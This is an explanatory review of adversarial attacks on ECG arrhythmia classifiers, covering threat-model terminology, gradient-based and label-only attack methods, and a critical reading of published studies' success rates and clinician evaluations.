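# Test-time input manipulation of biomedical classifiers: threat models and terminology

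## What the terms mean and how an attack is described

A biomedical classifier is a program that takes a measurement from a patient and returns a label, such as "atrial fibrillation", "normal" or "tumour". The measurement may be an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity at the skin, an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity, or a scan. Developers build most classifiers by machine learning, in which an algorithm adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs match the labels on a large set of examples. The weights then usually stay fixed while the model labels measurements from new patients.

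Test-time input manipulation is any deliberate change to the input of a trained classifier, whether large or small, computed or improvised. An attacker who wants a wrong label can use it without changing the model, or can interfere with training instead.

The idea of manipulating a classifier's inputs is older than deep learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) traces it to a 1988 paper and to work in 2004 on getting spam past linear filters. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published this taxonomy as AI 100-2e2025. In 2013 two groups independently found an efficient method for computing such manipulated inputs, and one of them coined the term "adversarial example" for altered images that a neural network mislabelled. Much of the vocabulary since then has come from image recognition, and it does not always fit electrocardiograms.

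### One ECG, from the hands to the cardiologist

De Guio, Rienstra and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced detection of atrial fibrillation in single-lead electrocardiograms*, evaluated a cloud-based classifier on 8,528 recordings from the KardiaMobile, a handheld ECG device that works with a smartphone. Atrial fibrillation is a common irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. The device is a good example because its signal changes form several times before it reaches the classifier.

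The user holds one electrode in each hand, and the device measures the voltage between the two arms, which is equivalent to lead I. That voltage is around a millivolt, so the electronics amplify it. The device then emits a 19 kHz tone whose frequency shifts by 200 Hz for every millivolt, and the phone's microphone picks up the tone through the air. Software digitises the sound at 44,100 samples per second, recovers the voltage, and stores it at 300 samples per second with 16 bits per sample. The stored file keeps only frequencies between 0.5 and 40 Hz and voltages within 5 mV of zero. A typical 30-second recording contains 9,000 samples.

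These numbers often need normalising before a classifier can use them. The recordings run from 9 to 61 seconds, and many neural networks need inputs of one length. *Detection of Atrial Fibrillation Using 1D Convolutional Neural Network* used the same recordings, and standardising the length turned 8,528 recordings into 10,151. Other pipelines also rescale the voltage. The classifier then produces its output. De Guio and colleagues tested the Willem platform, from the Spanish company Idoven, which lists the heart patterns it has and has not detected and gives interval measurements. In the study, cardiologists reviewed the recordings on which the platform and the existing labels disagreed.

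An input can change at nearly every point along this path. Another person can hold the electrodes, or something other than a person can supply the voltage. Interference can alter the tone as it travels through the air. Software on the phone can alter the samples, and so can anyone who can modify the stored file, the upload or the normalising code. An attacker can also leave the signal alone and edit the label on its way to the clinician, but that is ordinary tampering with a result, and no property of the classifier could prevent it.

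The effect of a manipulation depends on where it enters the system. A slow drift below 0.5 Hz mostly disappears before storage if it is added at the electrodes, but remains if it is written into the file. An experimenter who adds numbers to a stored recording has therefore assumed that the attacker has access to the file or the software, even if the paper doesn't include this assumption.

### Poisoning, evasion and adversarial examples

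Vassilev and colleagues divide the life of a predictive model into a training stage, in which an algorithm learns the model, and a deployment stage, in which the model makes predictions on new, unlabelled data. Data poisoning belongs to the training stage: the attacker inserts or modifies training samples so that the learned model misbehaves. An evasion attack belongs to deployment. The model is finished, and the attacker modifies its input to get a wrong output. (Backdoor attacks, which plant a response during training and set it off later with a chosen pattern, need control of both.)

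Their definition of an adversarial example is less settled than it looks. The glossary calls it "a modified testing sample that induces misclassification or misbehavior" at deployment time, with no condition on size. The main text adds that the sample is similar to the original, for instance by some measure of distance. Going by the glossary, an ECG with half its trace crudely blanked out is an adversarial example if the model gets it wrong. Going by the main text, it probably is not. (Anyone who cites the taxonomy's attack codes should also check for corrections. The publication record for Vassilev and colleagues notes an error on page x, where the index of codes begins.)

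In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found no consistent definition of "adversarial example". They chose a broad one, any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, and observed that most recent papers at the time meant something narrower: a restricted, often small, change to an example that the model had handled correctly. The narrower sense is more useful in medicine, provided it also requires the correct label to stay the same. An adversarial example is then an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, in a way that changes the model's label but not the correct one.

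Gilmer and colleagues also set out how much freedom an attacker might have. Their five cases carry over to an ECG without much strain.

| What the attacker may supply | Condition | An ECG illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | Starts from a given input; no human can detect the change | The altered trace looks identical beside the original |
| Content-preserving change | Starts from a given input; its content must survive | A visibly noisier trace that still shows this patient's fibrillation |
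| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real | A plausible trace from another person |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Any trace that shows fibrillation, from any patient |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A waveform that no heart produced |

Most research on adversarial examples concerns the top row of the table or cases close to it. Input manipulation covers the whole table, and the other cases matter. If someone replaces a patient's ECG with a healthy person's, the classifier returns "normal", which is the correct label for the signal it received, and the patient's fibrillation goes unreported. The model has made no error, so the usual definitions of an adversarial example do not fit, and even a perfectly robust model would not prevent this. Gilmer and colleagues anticipated such cases, writing that if an attacker has an easier way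 to the goal that needs no labelling error, the study of adversarial examples may be missing something important about that system's security.

Attacks outside the laboratory have often been crude. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages that marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made with simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring, without optimisation. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks, including masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. Neither case comes from medicine, but they suggest that a vocabulary built around small, optimised changes would leave out much of what attackers do when cruder methods work.

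Usage varies in medical writing. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* (Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat, 2021), a review for radiologists and developers, describes data poisoning as putting adversarial examples into the training data, and evasion as using them during deployment. This conflicts with NIST's glossary, which ties the term "adversarial example" to deployment. The review's description of poisoning also leaves out label flipping, in which the attacker changes only the labels on the training data. Yet it fits adversarial training, a defence in which developers routinely add correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data.

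### Three meanings of "test-time"

In machine learning, "test" refers to evaluation and does not imply an attacker. Developers train a model on part of their labelled data and use the rest, the test set, to estimate how the model will perform. Robustness researchers typically perturb each example in this set and count the errors. They have the model, the files and the correct labels, and no patient is involved. The results describe what could happen to inputs if an attacker had the same access.

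"Test-time" has a different meaning when an attacker alters live inputs. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, call this "test-time evasion" and add "operational" in brackets after "test" to show that they mean examples the system receives in use. The attacker has to gain access to the signal somewhere between the electrode and the classifier, and may not know the correct label.

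Someone could also corrupt the data that developers or buyers use to evaluate a model. Miller and colleagues count this as data poisoning, which they say can affect the training, validation or test sets. Developers use a validation set to choose settings such as the number of layers, so corrupting it can change the final model. Corrupting a test set leaves the model unchanged but alters its reported performance, which may affect a decision to buy or approve it.

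In the ECG study by De Guio and colleagues, the platform's positive predictive value (the share of its fibrillation alarms that were correct) rose from 75.2% to 78.0% after cardiologists rechecked the disputed labels. The platform's outputs hadn't changed, and no attacker was involved. Someone who dishonestly changed the labels could also shift the figure.

Even the NIST taxonomy uses "testing" in both senses. Vassilev and colleagues write that validation and testing usually happen before deployment, but they also define "testing data control" as the ability to perturb testing samples at deployment. A careful reader can tell from context which sense is meant, but "deployment" is less ambiguous for live inputs, as is "held-out test set" for the researcher's files.

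### The four parts of a threat model

A threat model is a description of what an attacker wants and can do. For a classifier, it must include the stage of the attack and the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge. Input manipulation happens at deployment, so only the other three remain to be specified.

Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' goals by the kind of damage: making a system unavailable, compromising privacy, or violating integrity by forcing wrong outputs. Evasion is an integrity attack. A targeted attack aims at one particular wrong label, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. The ECG recordings described above carry four possible labels: normal, atrial fibrillation, other rhythm and too noisy to read. An attack that changes "fibrillation" to "noisy" succeeds if it was untargeted but fails if it was aimed at "normal". A "noisy" result would plausibly lead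 to a repeat recording, whereas "normal" might lead to no further testing, so a clinician learns little from a success rate that pools the two. With only two labels, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same. The NIST taxonomy uses "targeted poisoning" in a different sense, for poisoning that changes the prediction on a few chosen samples.

Capability is what the attacker can control or access. The taxonomy lists control of the training data, model, testing data and source code. It also lists query access, which is the ability to submit inputs and receive outputs, and "label limit", a restriction under which a poisoner cannot set the training labels. Evasion requires control of the input. A full description would also give the perturbation budget (the largest change the attacker may make), with its measure and unit, and the point on the signal path where the change enters.

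An attacker's knowledge is separate from their capability, though people often confuse the two. In the white-box case, the attacker knows the whole system, including its architecture and training data. In the black-box case, the attacker knows almost nothing about the system but may be able to query the model. Gray-box cases fall in between, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. Miller and colleagues give the example of an attacker who knows the type of classifier and how its developers trained it but lacks their training set, and so builds a surrogate from other data of the same kind. An attack computed on a surrogate often works on the real model too, a property called transferability.

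An attacker can know a model without being able to alter its inputs, or the reverse. For example, an engineer could know every weight in an ECG model but have no means of altering a patient's recording. Miller and colleagues note that standard encryption would defeat an attacker who intercepts an input on its way to the classifier, however much that attacker knows. They add that published evasion attacks assume the attacker knows the input's true class, which an interceptor may not. In the ECG case, an attacker who wants to hide fibrillation would first need to know which recordings show it.

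A black-box attack is score-based if the attacker sees the model's confidence values and decision-based if the attacker sees only the final label. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, and they call black-box attacks the most practical kind. How practical they are depends on where the queries enter the system. Recording a thousand 30-second queries through the electrodes would take more than eight hours, while an interface that accepts files might process them in minutes.

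The white-box case is often unrealistic and is mainly useful as a worst-case test. It includes adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. Miller and colleagues accept that an attacker might know the classifier completely, but find it less plausible that the same attacker would know every detail of a separate detector running beside it. The order of moves also matters. Gilmer and colleagues observe that if the attacker has to commit to a method first, the defender can collect examples of its output and train against them. Papers on defences mostly assume that the defender commits first and the attacker responds, which makes defence much harder.

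### The formula and two ways to solve it

Write x for the recording, a list of n numbers, y for its correct label and f for the classifier, and suppose that f(x) = y. The attacker looks for a change d such that

‖d‖ ≤ e and f(x + d) ≠ y,

where ‖d‖ is the size of the change and e is the budget. For a targeted attack the last condition becomes f(x + d) = t, with t the label that the attacker wants.

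The assumption that f(x) = y is easy to overlook, but without it, any recording that the model already misclassifies counts as a successful attack even if nothing is changed. The platform that De Guio and colleagues tested detected 84.2% of the recordings that cardiologists had labeled as fibrillation, so roughly one in six of these would count as a successful attack while unaltered.

The formula also leaves out the condition that y must still be the correct label for x + d. The budget is used as a substitute for this condition, on the assumption that a small enough change cannot alter the correct label. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) defines a set of allowed perturbations, chosen for images to capture perceptual similarity, and says that better notions of similarity remain to be found. For an ECG, cardiologists would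 have to judge whether a change of a given size leaves the diagnosis intact.

Cardiologists, however, do not always agree on the correct label. De Guio and colleagues cite a screening study in which the diagnosis for 70 of 100 participants depended on which expert read the trace. The labels on their own recordings have gone through several versions. De Guio and colleagues count 758 recordings as fibrillation and 279 as noisy, while *Detection of Atrial Fibrillation Using 1D Convolutional Neural Network* counts 771 and 46. *Single-Lead ECG Arrhythmia Classification Based on Peak-Enhanced Attention Network*, which presents a more recent classifier, also uses the version with 771 fibrillation recordings. A recording whose label differs between versions could count as an adversarial example under one and as an ordinary error under another.

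The two most common measures of a change's size are the L-infinity norm and the L2 norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single sample. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance in n dimensions. The two can differ greatly for the same change. Changing one sample by 0.01 mV gives 0.01 mV in both norms, but changing all 9,000 samples by that amount gives 0.01 mV in L-infinity and about 0.95 mV in L2. A budget of "0.01" is therefore hard to interpret without a norm and a unit.

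One can also ask for the smallest change that alters the model's label. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) defines robustness this way. Measured in L2, the size of this change is the distance from the recording to the classifier's decision boundary, the surface on which two labels tie.

To find a damaging d, most white-box methods use the gradient. During training, a loss function measures how wrong the model's output is, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives, for each sample, the direction and rate at which a small change would raise that loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, moves every sample by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

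x + e · sign(gradient of the loss at x).

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes the input in one step, while projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. If a step takes the total change over the budget, PGD moves the result back to the nearest allowed point.

PGD is the stronger test, since a single straight step can miss errors that are reached by changing direction along the way. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues ran it from as many as 100,000 random starting points around single images and found that the runs ended with very similar losses. They conjectured that no other method relying on gradients would do much better, though they granted that isolated points with higher loss could exist. Against the strongest attacks they tried, networks they had trained on PGD examples kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and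 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Vassilev and colleagues list this approach, adversarial training, among three kinds of defence that have proved resilient, though they usually reduce accuracy on clean inputs.

### Why a chosen change does more than noise

An ECG classifier has to cope with noise all the time, yet a change no larger than that noise could defeat it. A toy example shows how, using numbers that fit the general argument from Goodfellow and colleagues to a 30-second ECG.

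Take a linear classifier that multiplies each of the n = 9,000 samples by the same positive weight w, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. (It would be a useless ECG classifier, since it only measures the average voltage, but the arithmetic is clean.) An attacker may change each sample by at most e. The worst choice is to push every sample the same way, so that each one adds e times w to the score. The score then moves by

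n · e · w = 9,000 · e · w.

Now let noise do the pushing. Each sample moves by e, up or down, on the toss of a coin. The pushes mostly cancel. Their average effect is zero, and because the variances of independent terms add, the typical size of what remains is

√n · e · w ≈ 95 · e · w.

The worst-case effect is √n, or about 95, times the standard deviation of the effect of random noise. Both changes move every sample by the same amount, so they have the same L-infinity and L2 sizes and differ only in their pattern of signs. The effect of noise would have to land about 9.5 standard deviations from its mean to reach even a tenth of the worst case, which will not happen in practice.

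Fawzi and colleagues proved the general version for linear classifiers. With high probability, noise in a random direction must be larger than the worst-case change by a factor of the order of √n to alter the label. The constants in the theorem leave a wide margin around that factor, so 95 is only a guide to scale. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations (2015)* works through a similar case with 2,500 dimensions and finds that the classifier tolerates random noise at least 15 times larger than the worst-case change. The square root of 2,500 is 50, but the paper set a tolerance of 0.01, and a criterion that counts rare label flips gives a lower figure than one based on typical noise.

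In an experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, training on random noise gave almost no protection against chosen changes. Their network for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. Training on FGSM examples reduced this error to 17.9% in a similar network, but training with random noise of the same maximum size left it at 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. In 2016, *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* offered a rival explanation but still described the linear one as generally accepted. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks (2019)* tested the linearity assumption directly. A network built from piecewise-linear parts divides its input space into regions and is exactly linear inside each one. If the linear explanation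 held, an input and its FGSM counterpart should fall in the same region. The paper found that they did not, and that the network was markedly less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one.

That counts against the explanation, but FGSM fools networks whether or not the explanation is right, so the attack's success was never strong evidence for it. The √n scaling may be better supported. Fawzi and colleagues extended it to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries curve only slightly, and their estimates matched results on the image networks they tested.

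With equal weights, the worst-case change in the toy example is a constant offset, the same small voltage added to every sample. A constant has a frequency of zero, and the KardiaMobile recordings keep nothing below 0.5 Hz, so an offset introduced at the electrodes would be removed before reaching the classifier. The same offset written into the stored file would survive unless the normalising step subtracted the mean.

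## Altered ECG recordings and the arrhythmia classifier

In *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2019) attacked a network that recognises heart rhythms. They used the same 8,528 KardiaMobile recordings from a public 2017 competition as De Guio and colleagues. Most were normal (5,076) or showed some rhythm other than fibrillation (2,415). They trained the network on 90% of the recordings and tested it on the other 10%, about 850.

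The classifier was a 13-layer convolutional network, which slides small learned filters along the signal. Han and colleagues describe it as the competition's winner. Its average accuracy on the test set was 88%, comparable with the best ECG classifiers of the time, so the attack did not depend on the classifier being inaccurate.

*Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack* (Han, Hu and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2020) assumes an attacker with white-box access and control of the file. The attacker knows the network's weights and each recording's correct label, and can change every stored sample by a small fixed amount. The attacker wants the network to label fibrillation as "normal" or give any other recording any wrong label.

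### Why gradient attacks leave jagged traces

PGD, the repeated gradient attack from the last section, leaves visible marks on an ECG because each step uses only the sign of the gradient. Two neighbouring samples, a three-hundredth of a second apart, can have gradients of opposite sign. The attack then pushes one to the upper limit of the allowed change and the other to the lower limit, which leaves a sharp corner in the trace. Han and colleagues call the results square-wave artefacts, and a physician would probably recognise that they did not come from a heart.

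Small changes are easier to see in an ECG than in a photograph because people look at an ECG as a line. In *ECGadv*, the second attack study on these recordings, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2020) took two lists of numbers that differed by a few small changes and plotted them both as grey-scale images and as curves. The changes were much easier to see in the curves.

Han and colleagues smooth the change to the recording during the search. PGD adjusts an underlying list of numbers, five bell-shaped averages smooth that list, and the attack adds only the smoothed version to the recording. The averages span 5 to 19 samples, or about 17 to 63 milliseconds. Because the gradient passes back through the smoothing, each step improves the change that the network will receive. Blurring only the finished change might stop the attack from working, because averaging neighbouring samples cancels much of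 a pattern that alternates from sample to sample.

The attack could change each sample by at most 10 units. Smoothing the perturbation keeps it within this limit, since a weighted average of numbers between −10 and 10 also lies between −10 and 10. The preprint does not specify the unit. Jia and Liao (2025), in the later attack paper *SCAR*, cite the journal version as an example of a 10-microvolt limit, which would be about a hundredth of the roughly 1-millivolt signal that the device measures between the hands.

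After the attack, the network misclassified 74% of the test recordings it had previously classified correctly. In one example, it labelled a normal rhythm correctly with 99% confidence, then labelled the altered version as fibrillation with 100% confidence.

The 74% success rate combines two goals. Altering a fibrillation recording counted as a success only if the classifier labeled it "normal", while for other recordings any wrong label counted. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often this attacker could hide fibrillation. Medical Xpress (2020) incorrectly reported that the system had read normal ECGs as fibrillation in 74% of cases.

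### What the clinicians could see

Two specialists examined the altered traces: a board-certified physician and a cardiac electrophysiologist, who specialises in heart rhythm. They did two tasks.

In one test, they looked at 250 pairs of ECG traces, each an original and its altered version, and judged whether both belonged to the same class. On average, they judged 246.5 pairs to be the same. This supports the claim that the alterations preserved the correct label, a condition the formula in the last section left out. It doesn't show whether the original label was right, and seeing the two traces together may have made it easy to answer "same".

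In the other task, the two specialists had to tell the altered trace from the original. They were right 95% of the time when plain PGD was used and 62% of the time when the smoothed method was used, with 100 pairs for each. Guessing would give 50%. On the pairs from the smoothed method, the electrophysiologist scored 65% and the other specialist 59%.

Smoothing worked, but less completely than suggested by the preprint's claim that the smoothed examples "cannot be distinguished from original ECG signals". If the 200 judgements were independent, guessing would produce a score of at least 62% in fewer than one in a thousand tries, so the specialists could probably detect a slight difference. They also had the original for comparison, which a clinician reading an uploaded ECG usually would not have.

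### Adding noise to an altered trace

If an attack worked only at one exact combination of 9,000 numbers, any disturbance before classification would undo it. Han and colleagues tested whether one altered trace was this fragile. They added Gaussian noise (random values that follow a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 5 units, smoothed the total change with the same five averages, cut off anything over the budget, and repeated this 1,000 times. The network misclassified all 1,000 results. The noise procedure still gave adversarial examples for 87.6% of the test recordings on which the attack had succeeded.

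Han and colleagues also spliced pairs of these traces together where the lines crossed, and drew new traces at random from the band that the 1,000 traces covered. The network misclassified these traces too. The failures around this one recording therefore fill a region, and the researchers concluded that adversarial examples are not rare.

The noise was weaker than it sounds, because smoothing removes most independent sample-to-sample noise. For these five averages, the standard deviation drops from 5 units to about 1.5, against a budget of 10. The result is also less surprising because random changes mostly cancel, so noise rarely causes a damaging change or undoes one.

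"Not rare" also needs qualifying, because all 1,000 traces started from an example that the gradient search had already found. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how often a clean recording would drift into that region by accident, and the √n argument suggests that this would almost never happen. The experiment does suggest that an attacker could tolerate small errors in delivering the change.

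Han and colleagues edited stored ECG recordings, so no altered signal passed through the electrodes, the 19 kHz tone or the phone. Medical Xpress reports that the researchers thought the attack would be hard to repeat on a real device because it would need direct access. The 74% figure also comes from one network with one set of weights, and an attacker without those weights might do worse.

### ECGadv and the measurement of smoothness

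Chen and colleagues attacked a 34-layer residual network, a convolutional network with shortcuts between layers, which another team had trained for the same competition and released openly. They used only the 6,081 recordings that the network already classified correctly. All their attacks were white-box and targeted.

Han and colleagues had built smoothness into the search. Chen and colleagues made it the thing to minimise. For a change d with samples d₁ to dₙ, their measure is

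smoothness(d) = variance of (d₂ − d₁, d₃ − d₂, …, dₙ − dₙ₋₁),

so a low value means a smooth change. Take a change that flips between +0.01 and −0.01 mV at every sample, and another that rises and falls gently once a second with a peak of 0.01 mV. Both have the same L-infinity size, and their L2 sizes differ only by a factor of about 1.4. On the smoothness measure, the flipping change scores about 18,000 times higher. It is also the one that a reader would notice.

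Chen and colleagues say that a score of zero means the change is a constant offset, but a steady ramp also scores zero because all its steps are equal. Neither alters the shape of a heartbeat much, so the measure still roughly serves their purpose. An offset is easily lost before the recording reaches the network, as the last section showed, so they kept the mean and variance of the altered recording fixed to stop normalisation from removing the change.

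They also considered dynamic time warping, which stretches the time axis to line up similar shapes before comparing them. It tends to agree with human judgement better than Euclidean distance does. A differentiable version took 12.28 seconds per step on their machine, while the smoothness measure took 0.05 seconds.

#### The cloud setting

Here the threat model is an attacker who knows the whole network and the correct label, can rewrite a recording before the classifier receives it, and wants one particular wrong label with as little visible change as possible. The attacker might be a hacker who intercepts uploads from a home ECG monitor, or a cardiologist who edits records to get them past an insurer's checks. (Chen and colleagues set aside the cruder trick of sending in someone else's ECG. They argue that ECGs are distinctive enough for a system to catch the swap by checking against the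 patient's earlier recordings.)

The attack reached its target label in 100% of attempts when the search minimised a mix of smoothness and L2. With smoothness alone, it failed only once, in one of the 360 attempts to turn "other rhythm" into fibrillation. With L2 alone, it did slightly worse, succeeding in 95% of attempts to turn "other rhythm" into "normal".

These rates are not comparable with the 74%, although they are much higher. Han and colleagues limited the size of the change and counted how often the attack succeeded within that limit. Chen and colleagues set no limit in this setting and looked for the smallest change that worked. An attack with no limit can in principle always succeed, since it could turn the recording into a real example of the target class. Chen and colleagues' success rate therefore means little by itself, and their result depends on how the altered traces looked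 to people.

In 81% of comparisons, online workers without medical training judged the smoothness-based trace closer to the original than the L2-based one. Three cardiologists then classified 12 original traces and 36 altered versions in shuffled order, without being told which were altered. All three gave every altered trace the same diagnosis as its original. This is good evidence that the alterations preserved the diagnosis, though with only 12 altered traces for each measure, a true disagreement rate of 22% would produce no disagreements about one time in twenty.

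The cardiologists said they relied on the intervals between peaks, whereas the changes fell mostly in the valleys of the wave. They attributed the subtle disturbances to instrument noise, so they saw at least some of the changes but did not find them suspicious. Escaping suspicion is a weaker property than being imperceptible, but it may be all an attacker needs. Nobody asked the cardiologists to pick out the altered trace, so their 100% agreement is not comparable with the 62% from Han and colleagues.

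#### The physical setting

Chen and colleagues also considered an attacker who sends interference into the device during the measurement to force a chosen label. This attacker knows the network and the patient's rhythm class, but not the recording or when it starts. The researchers had no patient simulator, a machine that feeds test signals to an ECG device, so they imitated the physical conditions in software.

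The researchers computed each change from one recording, averaging over random shifts in time and removing the frequencies that an ECG device would normally filter out. They added each change to 100 other recordings of the same class, with 200 random shifts. The average success rate was 99.64%. Shortening the change from 30 seconds to as little as 5 lowered the rate sharply in most cases. The rate fell much less when the target was "other rhythm", a broad class that is easier to make the classifier output.

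Chen and colleagues obtained the 99.64% figure under lenient conditions. To make one change work on many recordings, they set a minimum size for it as well as a maximum, and the cardiologists saw only traces from the cloud setting. The simulated filters were also looser than those of the KardiaMobile, the device that made the recordings. They removed drift below 0.05 Hz and mains hum at 50 or 60 Hz, whereas KardiaMobile files keep only 0.5 to 40 Hz. The real device would have removed any part of the change outside that range before storing the recording.

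In *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) built a signal generator that injected computed changes into ECG sensor readings. It altered the diagnosis 3 to 5 times in 40 attempts over two minutes. They attacked a different kind of classifier, which labels individual beats, so the use of physical hardware does not fully explain the gap between their success rate of roughly 10% and the simulation's 99.64%. The gap is still a reason not to treat the simulation as a measurement of what would happen at a bedside.

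### Searching with labels alone

Both of these attacks need gradients, and therefore access to the network's weights. *Hard-Label Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Deep Electrocardiogram Classifier* (Lam, Quan and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that needs neither. In its threat model, the attacker can submit as many recordings as needed but sees only the final label for each. The attacker has the recording to be altered and another that already has the desired label, and wants the first to receive that label while looking unchanged.

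Unlike a gradient attack, this attack starts from a recording that the classifier already gives the label the attacker wants. Suppose the attacker wants a fibrillation recording to be labelled "normal". The attacker starts with someone's real normal ECG, which looks nothing like the patient's trace, and changes it in small steps to resemble that trace while keeping the label "normal".

In each round, the attacker takes a random sideways step that keeps the distance to the patient's trace the same, then a short step towards that trace. One query shows whether the classifier still labels the result "normal". If it does, the attacker keeps the new position. If not, the attacker goes back and tries another random direction. The search soon reaches the decision boundary, where a step straight towards the patient's trace would change the label, and then moves along the boundary to points closer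 to that trace. The attacker lengthens the steps when most attempts succeed and shortens them when most fail.

Plain random steps produced the same jaggedness as PGD, so Lam and colleagues smoothed the noise before each step. They tried smoothing windows of different lengths on the ten worst recordings and chose 41 samples, about 137 milliseconds.

They attacked the same residual network as Chen and colleagues, using ten pairs of recordings for each of the 12 combinations of original and target label. The search took 31,564 queries on average. Submitting that many 30-second recordings would take almost 11 days through the electrodes, or just under nine hours through an interface that accepts one file per second. The interface's operator might well notice thousands of near-identical ECGs, but the study did not limit queries or model detection.

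More efficient methods already existed, and *ECG-ATK-GAN* (2021) describes one of them, HopSkipJump, a related attack that estimates a gradient from labels near the boundary and needs significantly fewer queries. Vassilev and colleagues write that recent black-box methods in general typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, which suggests that a method needing 31,564 was early and inefficient.

Two physicians, who had classified all the original recordings correctly, then judged the altered ones. Lam and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the physicians' diagnosis stayed the same while the network gave the target label, and 98.3% of attacks succeeded. The search keeps only traces that already have the target label, so the second condition was almost guaranteed, and the 98.3% mainly measures how often the physicians' diagnosis stayed the same. Both failures came from "other rhythm"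 recordings with "too noisy" as the target.

Lam and colleagues also reran ECGadv on their pairs and found that their own changes were 61.9% smaller in L2 distance. If those figures are plain L2 norms over 9,000 normalised samples, the typical change was about 0.11 standard deviations of the signal, against 0.30 for ECGadv. This does not show that black-box access is better than white-box access, because the label-only search reduces L2 distance directly and had tens of thousands of queries, while ECGadv was designed around smoothness, where the label-only attack's advantage was only 16.2%.

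A normal heartbeat starts with a small bump called the P wave, which is absent in atrial fibrillation. When the attack changed the classifier's output from fibrillation to "normal", it had added some waviness to the baseline. The paper suggests that the network responded to this waviness as it would to P waves, while physicians still saw an irregular rhythm. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on inspecting example traces, and the paper does not test it.

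The attacker in Lam and colleagues' study has access similar to a hospital worker's. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on healthcare AI, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe doctors and nurses as able to submit inputs and see outputs, but usually not the model's internals. However, Lam and colleagues queried an openly released model, so their study does not show that a commercial ECG service would allow the search or that the change would remain intact after the service's own processing.

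Nemoto, Rajapaksha and Perouli also attacked a heart-rhythm network without using its internals. They write in their abstract that black-box attacks need no "access to inputs", which can't be literally true of an attack that adds something to an input. They may have meant the training inputs.

### ECG attacks in 2025 and 2026

ECG classifiers remain vulnerable, although the networks in these studies are now outdated. Jia and Liao report that undefended standard ECG models had only 4.1% robustness against PGD in their December 2025 experiments. Recent attack papers mostly examine what kind of change an attacker might use, rather than whether an ECG network can be fooled.

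Some researchers still try to make the change harder to see. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* (2025) describes a white-box attack that concentrates on the short stretches of a signal that best separate the classes and also accounts for the signal's frequencies. Across several kinds of time series, it performed about as well as the best earlier attacks while reducing the L2 size of the change by about 17.4%. The improvement was smaller on ECGs, which the paper attributes to the ECG dataset having only two classes.

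Jia and Liao used a visible change. Their attacker knows one network and adds the same waveform to every recording, up to 0.2 mV on some chest leads, to cause any wrong label. A change that works on many inputs without modification is called a universal perturbation. Jia and Liao argue that a 10-microvolt limit is too tight for a universal perturbation because heartbeats vary so much between patients. They also argue that clinicians would dismiss high-frequency jitter as an artefact, so they kept the waveform smooth and below 15 Hz.

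They compared this with an older universal attack that was smoothed in the same way, but only after the search had finished. Both attacks used 12-lead ECGs, and the table shows the share of recordings on which each one fooled the network.

| Recordings and network | Smoothing after the search | Smoothing inside the search |
|---|---|---|
| PTB-XL, convolutional network used to compute the change | 80.27% | 82.46% |
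| PTB-XL, residual network | 16.60% | 58.09% |
| PTB-XL, hybrid of convolution and transformer | 34.78% | 30.95% |
| CPSC2018, convolutional network | 25.26% | 29.20% |
| Chapman-Shaoxing, convolutional network | 31.12% | 35.38% |

These results only partly support Han and colleagues' decision to smooth inside the search. Doing so made a large difference on the residual network but little elsewhere, and the two attacks also differ in other ways. The drop in the last two rows matters more to an attacker, since it suggests that a waveform computed on one hospital's data would fail on most recordings from another.

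The classifier output "myocardial infarction" (heart attack) in 90.2% of the successful attacks. Jia and Liao say that the waveform imitates a raised ST segment, the part of the trace after the main spike, which often rises during a heart attack. They don't explain how one fixed waveform could line up with that segment in hearts that beat at different rates. They report that cardiologists found changes of this size consistent with plausible disease, but don't say how many cardiologists took part or how many traces they read.

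If the cardiologists are right, someone who alters a healthy ECG until an expert would also diagnose a heart attack has arguably changed the correct label for that trace. The network's answer is reasonable for the signal it received, though wrong about the patient. This is effective input manipulation, but the altered ECG is an adversarial example only if the correct label is defined by the patient's condition.

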